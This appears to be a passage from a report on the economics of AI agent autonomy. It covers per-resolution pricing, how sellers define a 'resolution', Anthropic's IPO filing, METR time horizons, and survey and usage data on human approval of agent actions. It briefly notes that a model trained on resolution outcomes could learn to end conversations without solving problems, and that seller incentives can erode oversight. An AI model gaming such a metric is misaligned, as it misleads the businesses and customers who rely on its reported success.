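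Anthropic's reason for paying to remove an obstacle to autonomy may be that it profits from longer runs. The sums would support this on accounts billed by the token. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If that were all due to auto mode, and tokens per pull request stayed the same, a customer who used to spend $100 would spend $125. If the checks added 2% to that bill, Anthropic would be giving up $2.50 to sell another $25 of tokens. The 25% probably overstates the effect, because programmers who adopt auto mode early may already have been getting the most out of the agent.

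The order of the changes doesn't fit this reading well. Anthropic made auto mode the default first on subscriptions, where extra work brings in the least extra money, and left it optional on the accounts that pay for every token. It says it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic also had a safety reason to make the check free. Its own tests found that the check stopped more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, and many users had already turned off their prompts with no check in place. If Anthropic believed those results, it would not want anyone to avoid the check to save tokens.

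A subscription business can still gain from autonomy in ways that don't appear on a price list. Subscribers may stay longer, recommend the product at work, or choose it over a competing product that interrupts them more. These gains come slowly, and a developer would have to weigh them against a monthly computing bill.

### A fee for each resolution

Fin, formerly called Intercom, sells a customer-service agent of the same name for $0.99 per outcome, and its base plan of $49 a month covers the first 50. At that price, the shop's 5,000 resolutions would earn Fin $4,950 a month. After the shop drops the refund approvals, 6,500 resolutions would earn Fin $6,435, or 30% more.

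Profit rises faster than revenue. Suppose that Fin's seller pays 20 cents to run the model for each conversation, resolved or not, plus 5 cents for each refund that the agent completes. The computing bill rises from $2,000 to $2,075, while profit before other expenses rises 48%, from $2,950 to $4,360. The seller was already paying for the failed attempts, so nearly all the revenue from each extra success is profit.

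The shop gains more than Fin does. If each conversation an employee handles costs the shop $6, then 1,500 fewer conversations save $9,000, of which Fin collects $1,485, or about 17%. Salesforce would collect 33% at its price and HubSpot 8%. The $6 is invented, but sellers do charge between $0.50 and $2 for roughly the same event. This wide range suggests that competition and bargaining strongly influence the seller's share (θ in the earlier model), and that buyers keep most of the gain, at least until the agent makes an expensive mistake.

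The 30% rise depends on how the shop passes refunds to its staff. Fin lets a shop write a Procedure, a set sequence of steps for the agent to follow, and charges the full $0.99 when a Procedure ends in a planned handover to a person. If the shop uses a Procedure in which the agent finds the order, checks the policy and passes the case to an employee, who issues the refund, Fin earns $6,435 both before and after the shop drops the approvals. If the shop instead has a general rule that sends all refund requests to staff, Fin counts each one as an escalation and charges nothing, though the employee does much the same work. Fin then gains the full $1,485 when the shop drops the rule.

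A seller paid per outcome can earn the same fee with or without human approval if the contract counts the agent's share of the work as an outcome. A shop that uses Fin still gains by removing the employee who approves Fin's work, because it pays for that employee's time on top of Fin's fee and keeps all the savings.

### What counts as resolved

In June 2026 Salesforce announced that it would sell its Help Agent from July at $2 per resolution, with no charge "if the customer asks for a human or walks away unhappy". HubSpot gives its own definition of a resolution in *Understand the customer agent*. Zendesk explained its rules on a help page current in March 2026 and changed some of them in May. Sierra agrees the criteria with each customer.

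| Seller | Fee | When a silent customer counts as resolved | When a conversation that reaches a person still earns the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours after an answer | When the buyer built the handover into a Procedure |
| Salesforce | $2 | 2 hours in messaging, 10 minutes by voice | When the customer's last feedback is explicitly positive |
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2 (outside estimate) | 72 hours, if an AI check finds the answer relevant | Not charged |
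| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours after the customer's last message | When staff step in without the customer asking |
| Sierra | Set in each contract | Set in each contract | Not charged "in most cases" |

A customer's silence counts as a resolution under all four published definitions. The Pricing Conundrum argues that nobody can tell a satisfied customer who has gone quiet from one who has given up and bought elsewhere. Prasad Raje, a senior vice-president at Salesforce, conceded the point to Martin, saying of a customer who closes the tab that "we have no visibility into why". If that customer had exchanged at least two turns of messages with the agent and left no feedback, the shop pays $2. Salesforce's promise about customers who walk away unhappy therefore covers only those who say so. Under Fin's rules, a frustrated customer who leaves without asking for more help also costs the shop $0.99,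 unless the agent has detected the frustration and passed the case on. Yet Fin's marketing piece *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* describes the company as counting "only genuine, positive resolutions".

Suppose an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the refund never arrives, and the customer writes back five days later. Fin would cancel its charge if the customer returned to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. HubSpot finalizes the conversation's status 72 hours after the customer's last message, and later complaints do not change it. If the customer replies in the same email thread and the agent resolves the matter again, HubSpot charges a second time. Fin would earn at most $0.99 from the mistake, and HubSpot up to $1.

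The rules on staff takeovers also differ. HubSpot cancels the fee only if the customer triggers the handover, by asking for a person or by using a phrase or meeting a condition that the shop has set. It still charges if an employee notices a bad answer and takes over. Fin has a similar rule. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin also charges for a resolution when a customer asks for a person, the agent first requests some details, and the customer then stops replying.

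Under Zendesk's March rules, a request could also count as resolved because staff were slow to reply. When Zendesk's software emailed a customer a help article and the customer clicked on it, the request counted as resolved if neither the customer nor the staff replied within 72 hours. A commenter on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* complained that replies take longer than 72 hours in busy seasons, and reported that about 30 of 100 tickets checked by hand had not really been resolved. This is one customer's count, from 2025 or earlier. If the same share held for a whole bill, a fee of $2 per counted resolution would come to about $2.86 per real one.

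Some sellers have since changed their rules in the buyer's favour. In May 2026 Zendesk divided its resolutions into "verified" ones, where additional signals confirm that the customer got what they needed, and "contained" ones, where the agent dealt with the request and nobody followed up. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), it bills only for verified resolutions and no longer charges for automatic replies from its triage software. But it now counts both kinds of resolution in the automation rate it shows customers. If an agent had 4,000 verified and 1,000 contained resolutions in 10,000 conversations, the reported rate would rise from 40% to 50% with no change in the agent or the bill. A manager deciding whether to drop approvals could easily mistake that rise for an improvement in the agent.

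Fin also advises shops to set rules that send frustrated customers to staff, which costs Fin money each time. Salesforce offers transcripts to any buyer who disputes a charge. The buyer can use them to check that Salesforce applied its rules correctly, but they don't show what happened to the buyer's customer afterwards. Constellation Research raises this problem when it asks who audits the value.

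### What the fee rewards

A fee for each resolution gives the seller an incentive to end conversations without involving a person. The buyer wants nearly the same thing, and Sierra describes the two parties' incentives as "aligned". Their incentives diverge when the agent makes a mistake that the customer likes, such as a wrong refund of $80, because the customer's thank-you confirms the resolution and the seller earns its fee. After a wrong refusal, the seller loses the fee if the customer demands a person but earns it if the customer gives up.

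Under these billing rules, a seller loses at most its fee when the agent makes a mistake, though separate liability clauses and the loss of the customer may add to that. Through the fee alone, the seller in the refund example bears at most $0.99 of the $80 harm, or about 1%, but it receives about 17% of the shop's savings in wages. In the earlier model, that gap leads the seller to prefer too much autonomy.

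The fee is also the same for easy and hard conversations. Salesforce earns $2 for a password reset and $2 for a billing dispute that takes the agent thirty actions, which would have cost the buyer $3 at the per-action price. Staikos, a critic quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, says that most of large companies' service costs come from messy, emotional cases with missing information and exceptions to policy. A seller paid a flat fee gains most from removing approvals on simple requests, where mistakes usually do little harm. It gains less on hard requests, because they cost more to run and fail more often. This makes outcome pricing somewhat safer than the comparison of shares suggests, since the seller has less incentive to remove approvals where mistakes would hurt the buyer most.

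*Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* warns that people will game a measured outcome once money depends on it, and advises buyers to get the definition in writing. Training could have the same effect without anyone intending it. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained its own model, Apex, by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, so the model learned to repeat whatever had led to a resolution. If the training counted a customer's silence as a success, as the billing does, the model could learn to give answers that end conversations without solving the problem. A careful company would check for this with satisfaction surveys or follow-up calls.

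### Salesforce buys Fin

On 15 June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce (2026) listed better "autonomous resolution" and a lower cost of serving customers among the benefits. Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* that the purchase closed on 10 September and that Fin continues to serve its existing customers. Fin has more than 30,000 customers and says its agent resolves an average of 76% of queries without a human.

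Some of the $3.6 billion that Salesforce paid is probably the market's price for autonomy. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that the company's agent handles almost two million resolutions a week. At $0.99 each, that makes roughly $100 million a year, close to the recurring revenue that Intercom reported for the agent, so nearly all of the agent's income seems to come from the fee per resolution. But Salesforce also bought an established help-desk business, its customers and a team that trains models, and it did not publish a price for each part.

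Salesforce now owns two agents that do similar work, Fin at $0.99 and Agentforce at $2. The company presents Fin as the better fit for smaller firms that want to start quickly and Agentforce as the more customisable product. If the price difference lasts, that may mean large companies pay more for the same autonomy, perhaps because their staff cost more or because they find it harder to change vendors.

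### The company that earns is often not the one that trains the model

Many sellers paid per resolution rent their models from a developer. OpenAI says Zendesk tests new models, including OpenAI's own, and puts them into service in under 24 hours. Fin's agent first ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT and later on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic advertised that Fin on Claude resolved 51% of conversations before any tuning.

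In such an arrangement, the developer has little direct stake in the approvals. When the shop lets the agent pay refunds, Fin's revenue rises by 30%. If Fin rents the model and the example's whole computing bill goes to the developer, the developer's revenue rises from $2,000 to $2,075, or about 4%. The developer also earns the same 20 cents when a conversation ends with an angry customer asking for a person. Step 2 of the argument, in which the seller captures part of the buyer's gain, holds well here for the application seller. But step 3 concerns the developer's judgment about trust, and the developer is a different company with much less to gain.

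The developer does have an indirect interest, because sellers choose models partly on resolution rates. A developer known for reliable agents can win the whole account, which is worth far more than an extra 4%, and it can also lose that account. By the time of its Apex announcement, Intercom had moved about 100% of its English chat and email conversations to its own model, so any developer that had supplied the model for them lost that income while Fin's income kept growing. Bret Taylor also connects the two sides as a co-founder of Sierra and the chair of OpenAI's board, though that alone doesn't show that Sierra's contracts have influenced OpenAI's decisions about its agents.

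For Claude Code and Codex, steps 2 and 3 involve a single company. Both products earn revenue from subscriptions and tokens, so removing an approval raises revenue only indirectly, through longer runs and upgrades. The incentive to remove each approval is therefore weaker than it is for Fin, but one change to the default settings reaches every customer at once.

Fin now comes closest to doing both steps itself and charging a direct fee. It trains its own model, starting from an open one that someone else built, and sells the agent. It also defines what counts as a resolution and publishes the 76% success rate. A shop that uses this figure to decide whether the agent may pay refunds without human approval is relying on a company that can earn $0.99 each time the agent pays one.

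## What advertising and investor filings show

Fin's seller measured and published the 76% figure itself. Most public claims about agents working alone are of this kind. Some appear in launch posts for customers and others in filings for shareholders. Both show what a company believes people will pay for, though the law punishes false statements in filings more readily.

### Hours without help

In May 2025 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* that Claude Opus 4 had worked independently for seven hours to restructure open-source code for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. In September OpenAI reported in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that GPT-5-Codex had worked alone for more than seven hours at a time during testing. Two weeks later Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours". In its November post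 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reported that the model had worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

A customer ran the first of these tests, although Anthropic chose which customer to quote. The developers ran the rest. None of the posts included the number of attempts, the share that failed or how often a person stepped in, so each figure is best read as the longest run observed. If an agent had a 1% chance of lasting 30 hours, a company that started 200 runs would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one last that long.

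Other sellers have made looser claims. Replit, whose agent builds apps from a written description, advertised in September 2025 that its Agent 3 could run for up to 200 minutes, which is a product limit rather than a test result. Google introduced its coding agent Jules in May 2025 as "asynchronous", meaning it works in the background while the programmer does something else, but did not say for how many hours.

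Long agent runs don't always produce good work. In January 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, reported that a group of agents had run for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Programmers who examined the published code complained that many versions would not compile into a working program.

Anthropic's account of a similar project the following month is more informative. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that does this translation. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 of tokens. He published the code and listed its faults, including its continued reliance on an existing compiler for one step. He said most of his effort went into the tests and environment that the agents used to check their work. The agents ran without anyone approving their actions because he had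 done much of the checking in advance.

Claims about the share of cases handled without people have a different weakness, which is that a case can go unresolved without ever reaching a person. In its results for the quarter ending January 2025, Salesforce reported that Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations on its help site, resolving 84% and passing only 2% to a person. The remaining 14%, or about 53,000 conversations, were neither resolved nor passed on. Some of those customers probably gave up, so the 2% figure alone understates how much help the agent needed.

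### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes time horizons, the independent figures that people most often quote beside such claims. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

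| Model | Longest run advertised | METR's first estimate of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 30 hours | 1 hour 53 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | more than 24 hours | 2 hours 42 minutes |

The developers counted hours the agent spent running, while METR counted hours a person would need, so these columns don't contradict each other. An agent can spend a day on a job that would take a programmer an afternoon. The advertised hours are a poor guide to ability. Sonnet 4.5 had the longest advertised run of the three but a shorter time horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

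The time horizon is also a poor guide to how long an agent can safely work alone. A buyer who gives an agent unattended tasks at its time horizon should expect about half of them to fail. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 32 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a task length of about 45 seconds. That extrapolation is rough, since a few badly scored tasks would distort the top of the curve, but it shows how quickly the task length shrinks when a buyer needs reliability.

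METR's test also scores every failure as zero, whether the agent writes a slightly wrong function or deletes a customer's files. The time horizon therefore helps a buyer estimate how often an agent is right on its own, but not h, the expected harm from an unreviewed action. METR also says that its recent values are at the edge of what it can measure, because few of its tasks are long enough for the strongest models to fail.

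### What Anthropic told investors about growth

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The company listed on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

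Agents are prominent in Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic describes Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, as "autonomously reading files, navigating applications, and executing multi-step workflows" (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). It also says that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But its general name for such agents is "Virtual Collaborators", which "work alongside humans". Anthropic is presenting agents as able to take on larger jobs with people still involved.

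Most of Anthropic's revenue is what it calls "consumption-based", meaning businesses pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Before the filing was public, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* linked the growth to agents. The analyst said customers were using more agents to complete more steps, each task used more tokens, and customers were spending more with Anthropic as a result.

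Anthropic's IPO filing shows that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Customers approving fewer of Claude's actions could account for part of the increase, but greater use alone could account for all of it. A company would spend nine times as much if it went from 100 programmers using Claude to 300 and each gave it three times as many tasks, even if they approved every action.

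Quarterly revenue doesn't separate these causes either. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026 and $11.6 billion over the following three months, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and its revenue grew by another 47% in the third quarter. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers halfway through that quarter, when growth was slowing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to strong competition from OpenAI, unpopular Claude models and possibly the season. These factors would make any effect of the new default hard to see.

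### What an extra task is worth to Anthropic

*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Subtracting partner fees and marketing leaves 66 cents. In the earlier example, a person who stops approving the agent's actions goes from buying about $5 of tokens an hour to buying $36. At 85 cents on the dollar, Anthropic would keep about $31 an hour instead of $4.

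That would hold only if Anthropic had enough computing capacity to run the extra tasks, and it says in the filing that demand has consistently exceeded its available capacity. When capacity is full, one customer's unattended runs displace another customer's work, so dropping approvals adds revenue only if Anthropic raises its prices or gets more computers. Anthropic has ordered much more capacity, and it may have a much stronger interest in long unattended runs once that capacity arrives.

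Falling prices add to this interest. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If each task brings in 40% less, customers must run two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay the same. A buyer who approves every call has little reason to run more. At $60 an hour, the 120-call task costs $30 in approvals, $5 in final checking and $3 in tokens. Cutting the token price by 40% lowers the total from $38 to $36.80, or about 3%, while dropping the approvals lowers it to $8.

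Subscriptions also contribute to this, even though longer runs cost the seller money under a flat fee. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in the filing because they go on to recommend Claude at work. On this account, a subscriber who likes leaving the agent alone can be worth more than the subscription fee if their employer later pays by the token.

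Anthropic also presents itself as a customer of its own product. In an amended filing, it said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that code volume per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It said that staff could use several agents for work that would traditionally need a larger team. The study of 100,000 developers found that code changes rose far more than releases, so code volume is a weak measure of output. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work.

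### "Less human oversight" as a risk

Anthropic warns in the same filing that AI systems may "become more autonomous and capable of taking consequential actions with less human oversight", and could then cause harm at scale with nobody intervening (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic gives the year's cybersecurity incidents as an example of autonomy leading to unintended results (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

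Anthropic's warnings about liability bear more directly on the seller's incentives. The company says customers could sue it over harm done by an agent that they configured, deployed or supervised themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. It also says the law is unsettled on automated systems that cause injury or enter into binding agreements. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists the protection Anthropic's contracts provide among the uncertainties.

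In the earlier model, the seller's share of the harm, s, determines how much autonomy the seller prefers to give the agent. These passages suggest that Anthropic doesn't know its s. It could be close to zero for harm to the buyer if courts enforce the contracts. But s could be much larger than the contracts imply if courts hold developers responsible for what their agents do, and a cautious developer would then keep more human approval steps.

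Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could affect it, even if its own models caused no harm. If one company's failure damages the whole industry's reputation, the company at fault bears only part of the damage, so it has less reason to prevent the failure.

The warning about testing matters for step 3, in which the developer's judgment about whether an agent can be trusted influences the buyer. According to The New Republic, Anthropic concedes that some capabilities may become apparent only after it releases a model, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. The developer's judgment at launch is therefore provisional, and changing it would be expensive for the developer.

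### How much weight a prospectus carries

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue the company if its registration statement contained an important false statement or omission, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. A 1995 law that protects many company forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to check a figure such as the growth in its customers' spending. Advertising law also forbids deceptive claims, but it gives shareholders no similar right to sue over a claim such as "more than 30 hours".

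The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy, and a warning that the October version was incomplete and could change. Statements of belief are also harder to challenge than statements of fact. To contest a company's statement that it "believes" its agents will transform an industry, a shareholder generally has to show that the company did not hold that belief or that it made the statement misleading by leaving out facts.

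Risk warnings are weaker evidence than the revenue figures, because listing more of them protects the company. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that long lists are common in such filings, though SpaceX used only 38 of more than 250 pages. Mowshowitz calls these documents mostly repetitious boilerplate. He also argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company.

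So the passage about "less human oversight" is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. It is better evidence that Anthropic expects people to supervise AI systems less, since the warning makes sense only if they will.

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. It filed confidentially in June 2026, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported on 1 December 2026 that the listing had moved to the first half of 2027. The nearest substitute is a set of conference remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, reported in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. He said most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses. He also wants to combine Codex, which is helping to attract business customers, with ChatGPT in a single system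 that can carry out tasks independently. OpenAI was seeking money from private investors at the time. US fraud law also covers private fundraising, but an investor who sued under it would have to prove intent or recklessness.

### Paying for the absence of people

The clearest evidence that investors value automation comes from companies accused of faking it. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger founded Nate, an app that offered one-tap purchases on any shopping site. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that artificial intelligence completed these purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases. They say that effectively none of the purchases were automated and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand. They also allege that he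 hid the automation rate, even from most of Nate's staff. The SEC brought a parallel civil case.

If the allegations are true, Nate's shoppers may have received what they ordered and never known that a person had placed the order. The investors would have cared because a company that pays a contractor for every purchase can't grow cheaply. An approval prompt takes up the buyer's time rather than adding to the seller's costs, so the Nate case is only indirect evidence for the value of removing one.

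The SEC went further with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In a January 2025 order, it found that Presto had told investors its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders required human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at trial. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances. Presto's case is closer to the sale of agents than Nate's, because restaurants were buying the system to save staff time.

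The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has acted on similar claims made to customers. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, in an order that became final in early 2025. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, alleging that it had misled small businesses by claiming its phone agent could replace human sales staff and by making promises about earnings and refunds.

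In these cases, regulators pursued claims that were almost wholly false or that nobody had tested, which sets a low bar for sellers of agents. A developer is much less likely to face action for advertising its best run out of an unknown number, as long as the run took place, or for counting customers who stop responding as successes, as long as it publishes that definition somewhere.

### Which steps the documents support

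The documents only indirectly support step 1, that fewer approvals make an agent worth more to its buyer. Developers would be unlikely to advertise hours of unattended work if they thought customers disliked the idea. But customers may like the idea and then find that the work needs redoing, and the advertised run lengths don't come with failure counts.

The evidence is strongest for step 2, in which the seller captures part of the gain. Anthropic, which could be sued for misleading investors, told them that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and longer agent runs use more tokens. A shortage of computers weakens the link between longer runs and revenue for now, and Anthropic's figures don't show how much of its growth came from customers letting agents act without approval.

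One passage in the filing bears on step 3, though it concerns Anthropic's use of its own agents. Business Standard quotes Anthropic's belief that its safety work will let it "responsibly realise substantially more leverage from Claude" in developing new models. In other words, the company expects to gain more from its agents as it gets better at managing their risks. Outside buyers may not make the same judgement.

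For step 4, the filing shows how much money depends on growth. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Its third-quarter revenue, repeated for four quarters, would come to $67.8 billion. It also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it can pay next year's bills without relaxing any approval requirements. The pressure to relax them comes from later years, because only much higher usage could pay for the capacity it has ordered.

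Anthropic's customers also have some power to punish a bad verdict. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Losing one of the five after a serious failure would cost Anthropic about 5% of its revenue on average.

Shareholders have less power because Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".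 The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep when shareholders want faster growth, but it doesn't protect against the company's own need for revenue, which the founders share.

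## What surveys and usage records show

Anthropic expects people to supervise AI systems less. Surveys and usage records give different answers about whether buyers want that. In surveys, many companies say they will keep human approval before an agent changes anything important. Usage records show that programmers readily drop approvals when the choice is theirs.

### Companies that let agents change live systems

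In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reported on VentureBeat's surveys of companies with autonomous agents. In August, 56% either let agents make certain changes to production systems (the live software that customers use) based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were building their systems to allow this within a year. In July the figure was 75%.

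The 56% combines the 32% of companies that already allowed unreviewed changes with the 24% that were building towards it. Even the 32% allowed them only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The headline figure also falls when companies shelve their plans, so its fall doesn't show that any company reintroduced human review.

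VentureBeat had only 140 respondents in August, and 16% of them worked at companies without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way on the 56% figure. These respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each month had a separate group. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, a very large change for companies to make in a few weeks, which suggests that the two groups differed.

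A change in respondents' seniority doesn't explain the fall in willingness to allow unreviewed changes. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July. They were more willing than average in both months, so their larger share should have raised the overall figure. Among them, the share willing to allow unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. Some of the fall is probably real, though its size is very uncertain, and Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish a cause.

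Bad experiences may partly explain this. Among respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% reported that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. In an earlier round of the survey, reposted by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds of companies allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, but only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. Many companies were evidently planning to drop approvals without much faith in the tests that would replace them. If so, whether developers trust an agent may matter less to these companies than the cost of reviewers' time.

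Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed business leaders and found that 61% expect most of the agents they use to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with humans overseeing them. But 75% agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation alone. Deloitte sells advice on adopting AI, and survey respondents tend to agree with pleasant statements. Still, the answers show that leaders find it natural to say that agents should act alone while people stay involved.

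### What people would delegate and pay for

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about everyday tasks, such as booking travel or managing money. Each person rated nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted it to do the entire task in 15% of answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest.

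The respondents also named a price for an automated version of each task. The median was $10 for a single purchase or $5 a month, and almost 30% of the answers were zero. The table shows six of the nine areas.

| Area | Wanted AI to do the whole task | Median single payment | Median monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 25% | $6.50 | $5 |
| Travel | 21% | $5 | $3 |
| Personal finance | 17% | $10 | $5 |
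| Work | 11% | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 10% | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 10% | $5 | $2 |

People would pay most for help at work, where only 11% of answers favoured handing everything over to an agent. The stakes probably explain much of this, since a good result at work is worth more than a rebooked flight.

The statistical analysis distinguishes whether people would pay from how much they would pay, which the price lists do not. People who wanted more of a task automated were more likely to pay something for it, and the odds of a single payment rose 43% for each point on the five-point scale. Among those who would pay, however, wanting more automation made no significant difference to the amount. Trust in the AI also affected whether people would pay but not how much. The amount did rise when people expected the service to save them money, by about 17% for each point on a similar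 scale. This suggests that sellers can attract customers by offering autonomy and earning trust, but that the price customers will accept depends on how much they expect to save.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does most of the work and a person keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of usable written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or the final decision. About two-thirds expressed a wish for the AI to help or work alongside the person, and 48% included a request for it to carry out the task itself. The answers are better evidence that people want to stay involved than that they want to approve each step. People who wanted no AI didn't get the written question, so the 8.8%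 may understate how many people want control.

These answers are hypothetical because nobody in the study used an agent. Nobody had to answer a thirtieth approval prompt or discovered that a booking had been wrongly cancelled. The respondents were also unusually keen on AI, with 62% viewing it positively, and they answered as private consumers. A company that pays someone $60 an hour to approve an agent's actions may answer differently.

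### How Claude Code users supervise

Usage records avoid the problem of hypothetical survey answers. In Anthropic's February study, the share of sessions with full auto-approval doubled to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Anthropic attributes the increase to trust that builds up gradually.

Part of the rise in dropped approvals may reflect who becomes a heavy user rather than a change of mind. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them 152 days later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day, including weekends. People that enthusiastic may have been inclined to drop approvals from the beginning, while more cautious users used the product less. Following the same people over time would separate the two explanations.

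Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, but this is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction; in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user already had enough help. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

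The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users had little reason to walk away. Only the longest turns grew. The length exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The gain from leaving an agent alone for hours was therefore concentrated in a small part of the product's use, at least before the newer models.

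Anthropic also examined agents that other companies build on its model. It had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because a manual check found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. However, the figure may understate total oversight, because companies may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. It is an even less reliable measure of how often people approved actions beforehand, since a person can be involved without approving anything.

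The difference between simple and complex tasks is more useful, because errors of this kind affect both. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, as one would expect given a reviewer's limited attention. Agents therefore get less supervision on the tasks where they have the most opportunities to go wrong.

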